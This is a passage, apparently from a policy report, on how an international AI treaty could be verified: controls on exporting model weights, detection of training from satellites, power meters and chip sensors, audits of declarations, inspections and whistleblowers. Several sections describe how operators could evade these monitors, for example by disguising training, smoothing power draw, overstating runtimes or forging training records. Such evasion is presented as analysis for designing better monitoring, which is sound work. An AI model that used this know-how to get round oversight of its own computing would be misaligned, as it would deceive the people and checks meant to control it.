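Companies can also transfer technology by selling themselves. The AI company Manus developed its technology in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China blocked the sale in April 2026. According to 荣, this case helped push the government towards the new rules.

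Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the country, the technology, its use and the expected price. Iraq's suppliers had to report fermenters in a similar way. Within a week, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews notes that neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions.

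AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the exemption for online access would let Chinese companies keep expanding abroad while the government gained more oversight of sensitive transfers. The table compares the draft with the two American measures.

| What the owner does | US rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | US letter, June 2026 (withdrawn) | China's draft, October 2026 |
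|---|---|---|---|
| Sends weights abroad | Licence for closed models above 10^26 FLOP, with exceptions for partners | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence for restricted models |
| Lets foreigners query the model | No licence | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | No licence | Not addressed | Automatic licence, or none if already public |

### What a monitor could check

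Since border checks are of little use, a monitor would have to work where the weights are stored. It could require each holder to encrypt the weights, limit how many staff can open them, and have two people approve every copy. The storage standards in the 2025 rule were a step in this direction, though they applied to foreign recipients.

Access logs would record who opened the files, when, and how much data left the system. They would help most against a thief or a careless employee. A company that wanted to pass weights to a secret partner could edit its own logs, so the monitor would need to receive a copy of each entry as it was made.

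Limits on outgoing data are harder to get around, because model weights are much larger than text answers. Suppose a data centre produces 40 gigabytes of text a day and the monitor caps its outgoing traffic at 50. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 32 days to send a 1.6-terabyte model, and customers would get no answers during that time. A thief who used only 1% of it to avoid notice would need almost nine years. Storing the weights at lower precision might halve these times. A site that produced video would need a much higher cap. Guards would also have to control what people carried out, because a cap on traffic wouldn't stop someone from leaving with the weights on a drive.

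Auditors could check that a company followed these rules and that each declared copy was where it should be, but they could not rule out other copies. An agreement could, however, ban holding undeclared weights. Inspectors would first have to find the computer holding a suspicious model. They could then compare its weights with those of declared models to check whether it was derived from one, because light further training usually leaves most weights close to their original values.

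### Whether controls on weights are worth having

The case for controlling transfers is strongest for the weights of the most powerful closed models. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $140 million, while copying the resulting weights costs almost nothing. Only a few companies hold such weights, and they have strong commercial reasons to protect them. If a training ban left those weights unguarded, a violator could gain more from a single theft than from years of secret training on a small cluster.

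Open publication limits what controls can achieve. A thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best freely available one, which may be small. Any agreement would also have to accept existing open models as a permanent starting point for violators, because nobody can recall every copy. It could forbid new releases above a threshold, but governments would then have to reverse their policy, since both the 2025 American rule and the Chinese draft favour open publication.

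Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, doubts that many controls on AI software would work. Under American law, officials considering a control on an emerging technology must ask whether other countries are developing it, how the control would affect American developers, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean thinks the answers weigh against controlling AI software, and that any future controls should be narrow. This is a good argument against requiring export licenses for ordinary AI programs, but it is less convincing for the weights of a few leading models, which foreign developers can't reproduce without a very large training run of their own.

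Banning the publication of model weights would raise far more free speech problems than requiring companies to secure weights they have already chosen to keep secret. In the encryption cases, courts protected source code partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights that way, so an American court might give them less protection. But researchers study and modify published weights, and a ban would still restrict what scientists could share. A treaty would not remove this obstacle, because the First Amendment also limits what the US government can do under treaties.

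## Physical signs that a data centre is training a model

Computing uses electricity and gives off heat, and an outside observer can measure both without asking the operator for records. Closer measurements reveal more. A satellite can locate a large data centre but can't detect what it is computing. A meter on the site's power line may detect the rhythm that training produces in power use, and a sensor beside a single chip can usually distinguish training from inference.

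### What satellites and electricity records reveal

AI chips produce so much heat that most modern AI data centres need large cooling equipment outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. Epoch AI's analysts look for candidates in news reports, permits and pictures of freshly cleared land. They then identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers can use.

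Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But when it treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure for a site estimated at 100 megawatts is probably between about 70 and 140 megawatts.

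In late November 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 96 sites whose computers could draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. In early December, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Even at the top of that range, about a fifth of the world's capacity would be missing.

Coverage of China is especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of the data were Chinese, which reflects what analysts can verify from open sources more than where companies are building. One of the Chinese sites is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, largely from satellite images and cooling equipment, that it has 170 megawatts of computer power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest known site,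 SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but Horinger could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks at the usual 40% of peak speed.

Other public lists are broader but contain less information about AI. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists 403 very large data centres in the contiguous United States, with candidates checked against aerial and satellite images. It uses a model to estimate a site's power capacity where no figure was available, since capacity closely follows floor area. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cautions that public listings vary in completeness and accuracy.

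Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs that 1,000 H100s could finish in a month, so satellites would miss many of the sites that could be used to break it.

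Electricity records can also point to large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws at least 10 megawatts day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use far less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137 in the United States. A utility could give a monitor a list of candidate sites, but the monitor would still have to work out which ones contained AI chips.

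Once monitors have found a site, they can learn little about what it is doing from its capacity and heat. Drones with thermal cameras can help show when a data centre has started operating, but training and inference both produce heat. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. At a 1,000-megawatt site, that range spans 200 megawatts, more than all the computers at Horinger can draw. A large hidden run could therefore fit within the normal variation in a big site's electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that total energy use sets only a weak limit on how much computing took place, and a tighter one if inspectors can rerun the declared work.

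### Why training has a beat

In most large training runs, each chip processes its share of a batch of text, and then all the chips exchange results before starting the next batch. The chips use more power while calculating than while exchanging results. Because they all switch between the two at nearly the same moment, the power use of the whole cluster rises and falls with each batch.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this cycle using published measurements. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second, calculation takes up 55% to 80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. If a site's computers drew 100 megawatts, the load would fall to about 70 megawatts and recover in every cycle until the run ended.

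According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power draw of large clusters may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds, during training. The length of the cycle depends on the model, the batch size and the network, so a monitor has to look for a range of cycle lengths.

During inference, each chip's power use fluctuates, but the fluctuations are not in step, so they partly cancel out across the site. This is because a chatbot's users send questions at different times, and the servers constantly add new requests and remove finished ones.

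*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that when most of a cluster's chips work on one training job, the rhythmic swings in power draw can threaten the stability of the electricity grid and damage equipment. Operators therefore have good reason to smooth them out. Although these swings are evidence of training when they appear at the meter, their absence doesn't prove that a site is only doing inference.

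### A meter at the site boundary

The best test of this idea so far used simulated data. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre's power meter readings, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own model for inference. They compared five-minute recordings from sites dominated by one training run with those from sites dominated by inference. Both kinds of site also ran a few small training jobs in the background.

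The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because every chip must wait for the slowest one, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A simple test for one fixed rhythm caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It divides the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each rhythm in each piece, and looks for a strong rhythm that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

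With the alarm set to go off for 1% of the recordings dominated by inference, the method detected all the training runs with moderate drift and 96% of those with the most drift. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary utility meter that reports every 15 minutes would be useless for this because it averages about 900 beats into a single number.

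In these simulations, the main training run used 90% of the site's AI power. The method also detected every run that used 20%, the smallest share Kimpson and colleagues tested. If a company used 92% of its chips for a chatbot and 8% for a forbidden run, the regular power swings from training would be much fainter. A monitor could respond by metering each hall separately, because 8,000 training chips that disappear in the total for a 100,000-chip site might be most of the load in one hall.

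The results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real site. Ko and Zhu could compare their training model with public power traces only in general terms, because companies keep detailed measurements of whole data centres private. The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues chose its settings themselves and have not checked it against measurements. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, honest sites will set off the alarm more than 1% of the time.

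Grid operators already collect readings from substations about once a second, but this is too slow for this method, which found only a third of the runs at that rate. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) instead uses such readings to check whether the loads of several data centres rise and fall together. This could help detect a training run split between sites that are each too small to attract attention.

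Their measure is the share of the variation in power use that a single common pattern can explain. For three sites, it is about one third if their power use is unrelated, 0.8 if every pair has a correlation of 0.7, and 1 if all three are perfectly correlated. The calculation also shows which substations contribute most to the pattern, so a monitor would know which sites to visit first.

Chaudhary and colleagues designed the method to protect the grid and tested it on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. The method distinguished synchronised from normal periods much better than chance. However, they assume that the exchange of results lasts 10 to 30 seconds and causes a surge in power, while in Ko and Zhu's model power drops briefly about once a second. Determining which description fits, and whether substation readings are frequent enough to catch the change in power, would require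 measurements from a real run across several sites.

### Sensors at the chip

An inspector who can measure power use at the chips can detect training without needing thousands of them to act in step. Training has a stage that inference lacks, in which the chip updates the model's weights. This stage mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power than during heavy calculation, and the dip has a recognisable pattern.

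Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for such patterns on one Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Software trained on recordings of some of the models was right 97% of the time when it sorted recordings of the others into training, inference and non-AI work.

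The test was slightly easier than real monitoring would be, because Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording included at least one complete weight update. An inspector would not know when updates happened and might need to record for longer. The models were also small enough to train on a single chip.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes training from other work using nine counters that Nvidia chips already have, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Reading the counters once a second does not slow the chip down or expose the model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, including some on servers with up to eight chips. The classifier was 98.2% accurate, and it also usually worked on types of data-centre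 chip it had not been trained on.

Software on the operator's own machine reads the counters, so an operator could report false numbers or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future chips will protect the readings from tampering. A monitor can own and seal an external probe, but someone has to install and guard it. A site with 100,000 chips might need 100,000 probes, compared with one meter on the power line.

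Probes could also expose company secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier researchers who used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's structure and even users' text. A monitor could reduce this risk by recording less detail. Accuracy barely fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 readings, though nobody has shown that the remaining data would be safe to share.

### Comparing the work with the declaration

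A classifier has to learn what training looks like, including forms that nobody has tried yet. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes the opposite approach, in which software learned only what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged everything else.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electric current from one H200 chip running a small language model. The declared activity was reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. On the day of the main test, the chip also ran 188 hidden training episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

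The detector raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The chip ran inference for less than half an hour. No alarms occurred during inference, but the period was so short that the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. A monitor would need weeks of recordings from a busy commercial service before it could rely on the measured alarm rate.

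An alarm in this system means that the work was undeclared, but that work may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared scientific-style calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The system could still suit an agreement that required operators to declare everything, because inspectors would then have reason to ask about any undeclared work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

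Like UNSCOM's monitoring in Iraq, the method needs a good baseline. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the declared recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading, so inspectors would soon have noticed the gap. A corrupted baseline is more dangerous, because the monitor can then miss training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would have to witness the original recordings and occasionally run known training to check that the monitor flagged it. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using a brief baseline from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

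A large company may serve dozens of models to millions of users, and the baseline would have to include each type of work. Kimpson tested three types with one model, so the effort needed at a real site is unknown.

### What disguise does to these results

An operator who tries to hide training can lower the detection rate considerably. On the disguised work that was hardest to detect, the accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught the hardest disguise only 48% to 88% of the time, although an additional test designed for that disguise raised the rate to at least 98%. Some of this is an arms race, in which each side does better after seeing what the other is doing.

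Disguising training also reduced its speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At those rates, a 29-day run would take between 40 and 94 days. In Kimpson and colleagues' study, the most effective disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result, though they measured this on a very small model.

These costs would put off many companies because they compete on speed. They may not stop a government, since the cheapest disguise in these tests was not far above the 30% extra cost that Scher and Thiergart expect a determined state to accept. The estimates also leave out the smoothing that operators may already do to protect the grid. A monitor could avoid this problem by placing its meter closer to the chips, before the load is smoothed, but it would then need more meters and more access.

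### Three false alarms a day

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would produce about 276 a day, more than inspectors could investigate.

A single alarm is weak evidence if violations are rare. Suppose that one site in 100 is secretly training, and that the meter detects training in 96% of periods when it occurs and gives a false alarm in about 1% of periods when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, an alarm in one period would be correct about half the time. If only one site in 1,000 were training, it would be correct about 9% of the time.

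The solution is to wait, because a training run lasts for weeks and should set off many more alarms than would occur by chance. The table is based on the assumption that one period's result does not affect the next.

| What the site is doing | Share of periods with an alarm | Alarms expected in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only | 1% | 3 |
| Training, well disguised | 8% | 23 |
| Training, undisguised | 96% | 276 |

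A monitor could wait for at least ten alarms from a site in one day before acting. A compliant site would reach ten on fewer than one day in 1,000, and the 96 sites together would produce a false case about once every two weeks. The well-disguised run would almost always reach ten, even though the meter missed it in 92% of periods.

Kimpson and colleagues used a more flexible rule that adds up the evidence continuously and can raise an alarm at any time. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at honest sites. When training runs used the most effective disguise the researchers found, the rule caught 44% of them within an hour and 87% within a day. Some of the remaining runs looked so much like inference that the rule would not have caught them no matter how long the monitoring continued.

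Sensors on individual chips have a similar problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. At a site with 100,000 chips doing only inference, it would flag about 3,060 of them at any moment. If 8,000 of the chips were really training, it would flag about 10,700 in all. A monitor that knew the site's normal error rate could notice that difference, but it could not notice 16 extra chips.

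### Innocent work that looks like training

Monitoring for longer helps only with random errors. If an honest site has a machine or program with a regular pattern close to that of training, it may set off the alarm in every monitoring period. As this evidence accumulated, inspectors would become more confident that the site was training a model when it was not.

Kimpson and colleagues found that the power-management system of an Nvidia A100 produced a cycle of two to three seconds whenever the load varied. Some kinds of inference may also produce a cycle, such as running a model over a large collection of documents in regular batches. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep a list of cycles that come from their own instruments and discard signals that match. A monitor could draw up a similar list for each data centre, but would need access to the equipment to do so.

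The draft treaty would also allow smaller training runs, which could have the same beat as a forbidden one. The beat doesn't measure how many operations the chips have done, so an alarm might correctly indicate training without showing whether the run had passed the limit. To check the total, inspectors would need to combine the sensor's findings with the number of chips and the operator's logs.

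### Reinforcement learning

The most important gap in these experiments is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good solutions. None of the four studies of workload detection lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. This makes their high accuracy less reassuring, because developers now use the method heavily to improve reasoning and programming. Much of a reinforcement learning run can be inference, because the model has to produce the attempts first. A classifier trained to separate training from inference may therefore label most of the run as inference, which would be technically correct but would miss that the run is training a model.

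Suppose a run spends 80% of its chip time producing attempts and 20% adjusting weights. If the same chips alternate between the two jobs, a meter might pick up the training beat a fifth of the time. If separate chips do the jobs side by side, about a fifth of the load would have a beat. The monitor might still detect some training, but it could badly underestimate the size of the run. If it counted only the computation it recognised as training, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to be 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit.

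These runs can also be small. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. The further training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, which was largely reinforcement learning, used about twice that much compute on 512 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, which is far too little for a satellite to detect and less than 1% of the load at a site with 100,000 H100s.

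While a model is generating attempts at a task during training, a chip may do exactly the same arithmetic as it would when answering a customer. The work is part of a training run because the answers go back into the developer's software, which uses them to change the weights. A power meter can't show where the answers go, so inspectors would have to trace them through the operator's logs or rerun some of the work.

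## Declared training records and inspections

A declaration is an operator's own account of what its chips did. It would list the models the operator trained or ran, the code and data it used, and the chips and time each job took. Sensors may detect training in a data hall, but inspectors need the operator's records to find out which model is being trained and how many FLOP the training has used.

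Inspectors would have to check that a declaration is both true and complete. An operator could describe forbidden training as chatbot work or leave it out altogether. If it described 92% of its computing honestly and omitted the rest, every entry inspectors tested would be correct.

### Checking that a declaration is true

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the method that later designs build on. Shavit adapted it from proof-of-learning, a 2021 technique for proving who had trained a model. It works like this:

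1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals. It also keeps the code, the settings and the training data in the order it used them.
2. The developer runs these files through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the strings to the inspectors. Each string works as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight would produce a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
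3. The inspectors later pick a few intervals at random.
4. The developer loads the files for those intervals onto a computer that both sides trust, which confirms that they match the fingerprints.
5. The trusted computer starts from the weights saved at the beginning of an interval, repeats the training, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.
6. The inspectors learn only whether the two sets of weights match.

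The fingerprints stop the developer from changing its records once it knows which intervals the inspectors have picked, but it could still prepare false records in advance. For example, it could report one long run as five short ones, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. To prevent this, Shavit proposes making every run start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short declared number.

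Outright forgery is harder to rule out. Researchers have already found ways to fake proof-of-learning records. Unlike an ordinary forger, a treaty violator would have the true records of the run to work from, and it might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists tests for forged code and data among the unsolved problems.

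Forgery would be harder if developers had to submit fingerprints of all their training data before a run began. But that would not work for reinforcement learning, which produces much of its data during the run.

### How many entries to check

Suppose a company declares a year's work by 100,000 H100s, and 8% of the entries are false because those chips were really training a forbidden model. Assume that each entry covers the same amount of chip time, that inspectors pick entries at random, and that a rerun always exposes a false one. The chance of catching the company is then:

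**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false entries)^(number of entries checked)**

If 8% of the entries are false, 36 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table also shows how many checks would be needed if a rerun exposed a false entry only half the time.

| Share of entries that are false | Checks needed if reruns always work | Checks needed if they work half the time |
|---|---|---|
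| 8% | 36 | 74 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 600 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 6,000 |
| 0.016% (16 chips in 100,000) | About 18,700 | About 37,400 |

The number of checks depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the size of the site. If each entry covered one hour on an eight-chip server, a trusted cluster of 100 H100s could check 18,700 entries in about two months. Training entries would take longer, because checking one hour of a run on 1,000 chips would take the same cluster ten hours.

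### Getting the same answer twice

These figures hold only if inspectors can recognise a match. AI chips round their results at every step, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Two repetitions of the same training run can therefore produce increasingly different results, even if nobody has cheated.

*OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition of training as difficult to deploy, because the techniques that make it possible can raise costs or change how the developer trains. Its method instead compares the calculated changes to the weights and accepts differences within a margin set by experiment. The margin must be wide enough for honest developers to pass, but narrow enough that a cheat can't hide unreported work inside it.

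Exact checks are closer to being practical for inference than for training. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran several models repeatedly on Nvidia chips and got results identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, software and settings were the same, except with routines used for some compressed models. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of the chips' results, including a full pass through a model with about 4 billion weights. An operator would have to record how many requests each chip was handling at once, which is one number per step, and inspectors could then give a plain pass or fail.

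This removes most opportunities to cheat, but perhaps not all. When a chip was reading long prompts, the results were the same regardless of how many requests it handled at once, so an unreported request might leave no trace. The program also can't replace real chips for large checks. An expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips multiplies the cost by about 10,000.

### Finding work that the operator left out

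Inspectors can't find undeclared work by rerunning what was declared. An operator can make room for undeclared work by exaggerating how long the rest took. Suppose a company says that its chatbot kept 100,000 chips busy all year at 40% of their peak speed. If the chips actually ran at 43.5%, they finished in 92% of the year, leaving 8% for a forbidden run. The chatbot's answers would be genuine, so they would match when inspectors repeated them.

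To catch this, inspectors would have to know how fast the work should have gone. Baker and colleagues also list estimating that speed as an open problem. Sensors like Kimpson's, which flag work that doesn't match the declared kind, could provide a separate check.

Shavit suggested collecting evidence inside the chips. At random times, about once every ten days, a chip's built-in software would pause its work, copy the weights in its memory to the operator's storage, and keep a fingerprint of them. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the operator which declared run had produced each set of weights. An undeclared run would leave weights that the operator couldn't match to any declared run.

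Shavit estimated that a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. This assumes the run could be hidden anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections needed rises with the stock of chips and falls with the size of the run. Under otherwise the same assumptions, catching a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP among the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would require about 4.7 million inspections a year and 4,700 inspectors.

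The method also needs security features that many existing chips lack. Shavit had no reliable way for a chip's software to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

Another option is to monitor all data entering and leaving the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would fingerprint all traffic on every data line. Inspectors could later pick any fingerprint and require the operator to show, on trusted computers, that declared work had produced that data. An operator could still train a forbidden model inside, but would struggle to get the weights or the model's answers out unless someone carried them out on a drive. The device is still a design, though its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build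 a demonstration version in a few months.

### What to do while the technology is immature

The main proposals for an inspection system use much the same tools and differ most in how they deal with the tools that aren't ready.

Scher and Thiergart would make up for missing technology with more access. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and examine cables today. One measure they favour relies on such inspections. It divides a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links can carry text answers but not the larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code. The limit would rule out some lawful work, such as serving video, and it might not stop new training methods if they need less communication between chips.

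The limit works much better for a high threshold than for a low one. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would take about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP without outside help, but only about 226 days to reach 10^24. Inspectors under the draft treaty would therefore still need another way to check what each group was doing.

Baker and colleagues would rely on six overlapping layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. The layers must also cover every route to a violation. If reruns catch 95% of false declarations but the system finds only 20% of hidden data centres, a sensible violator would choose to build a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the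 technical layers until research has made substantial progress, while states could start using the human layers fairly soon.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting new, simple monitoring hardware in every data centre and building one jointly verified data centre to check the declarations. They designed the scheme for hard conditions, including training spread over many small sites and chips that do secret military work. They conclude that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

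Checks under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start before the equipment is ready. Under Article IV, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve each training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it began. Operators would have to submit all their training code and data, and could use only approved techniques. Article VII would require continuous checks at declared sites. If the treaty's technical body decided it couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they were off.

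The power-off rule is the most dependable safeguard in these designs, because a chip without power can't train anything. It could also be extremely expensive. If Harack and colleagues are right that nobody can yet verify data-centre computing, a strict technical body might have to shut down much of the world's AI industry on the first day. Governments would press the body to accept weaker evidence instead.

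Article X provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. During those hours, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, but this would not stop an operator from deleting files. A bigger weakness is that each inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a sanctions panel.

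### What inspectors might learn

The strongest objection to inspections is that inspectors could learn too much. Scher and Thiergart say that in some futures a government might guard its model weights and code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Inspecting military data centres could also expose war plans or intelligence sources.

The draft treaty bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training site. But its technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A French company's declarations would therefore reach the governments of its American and Chinese competitors.

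The most promising way to inspect sensitive files is to bring them into a closed room and let almost no information out. In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, while the inspected side guards the room and controls every connection to the outside. The results of 3,200 pass-or-fail checks would take up 400 bytes, one four-billionth the size of a 1.6-terabyte model.

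The two sides would still have to agree on the chips, since China distrusts Nvidia's and the United States would probably distrust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its software to run on the inspectors' chips, but different chips round numbers differently, which brings back the problem of inexact matches. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary trust "a tall order". MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work still describes trusted computing infrastructure as a target for research.

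Cankaya and colleagues' network device avoids part of this problem. Fingerprints would travel to the inspectors as light in a fibre, and a passive splitter would give the operator a copy of that light. The operator could confirm that only the expected fingerprints were leaving, so the two sides would not need a processor that both trusted. They would still need a trusted place to examine the data behind the fingerprints.

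A secure enclave could provide such a place inside an ordinary chip. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the chip uses its built-in secret key to sign a report on the software it has loaded. Both sides can check the report before they hand over any data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, testing models without exposing them.

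Enclaves are less convincing against a hostile government. Both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Ansari reported in April 2026 that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, which ruled out using them for large training runs.

Zero-knowledge proofs let an operator prove mathematically that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data, which would remove the need to trust any hardware. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), their main drawback is the amount of computation they require, while repeating parts of a training run takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance. Shavit judged in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs could not yet handle the largest training runs.

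None of these methods would necessarily satisfy a defence ministry. The draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This may be necessary to get governments to sign, but a government planning a forbidden training run would naturally hold it at its most secret site.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff often know what the records leave out, as the defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Large AI projects involve many people who could talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who build and maintain the data centres. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%, so a government careful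 to hide a violation would keep the group small and watch its members closely.

An agreement can make it safer to report violations. Under Article X of the draft treaty, countries could not punish whistleblowers or their relatives, and confidentiality contracts would not bind anyone who reported a violation. Countries would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors should regularly meet employees in person, because a government could otherwise intercept a report or lock up the person who sent it. Employees could also review some of their employer's declarations in confidence and tell inspectors if something was missing.

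Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody volunteers information. Inspectors could ask several engineers separately what a cluster did in March, then compare their answers with each other and with the declaration. Article IX of the draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and place auditors in some high-risk organisations. Officials from the researcher's own government could sit in, supposedly to prevent misconduct, but a researcher with something to report would be much less likely to speak up in front of them.

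Interviewers could keep to a narrow list of agreed questions to protect trade secrets. For example, answering "Did you work on any training run that is missing from this list?" would reveal very little about how a model works.

These methods need no new technology, but they may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed to develop a model. They suggest that developers might have to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations too, although a government that controlled the training could remove that behaviour. Removing it would require a person, who could also disclose what had been done.

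## Matching trade records against computing use

An operator could account for everything its declared chips did while other chips trained a forbidden model at an undeclared site. Trade records can help a monitor notice the undeclared chips, and site records can help it notice hidden work on the declared ones. To look for both, the monitor would need reconciliation, which means comparing two accounts of the same thing and explaining any difference.

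### Counting chips and chip-hours

One comparison is between the chips that should be in a country and the chips that inspectors can find there:

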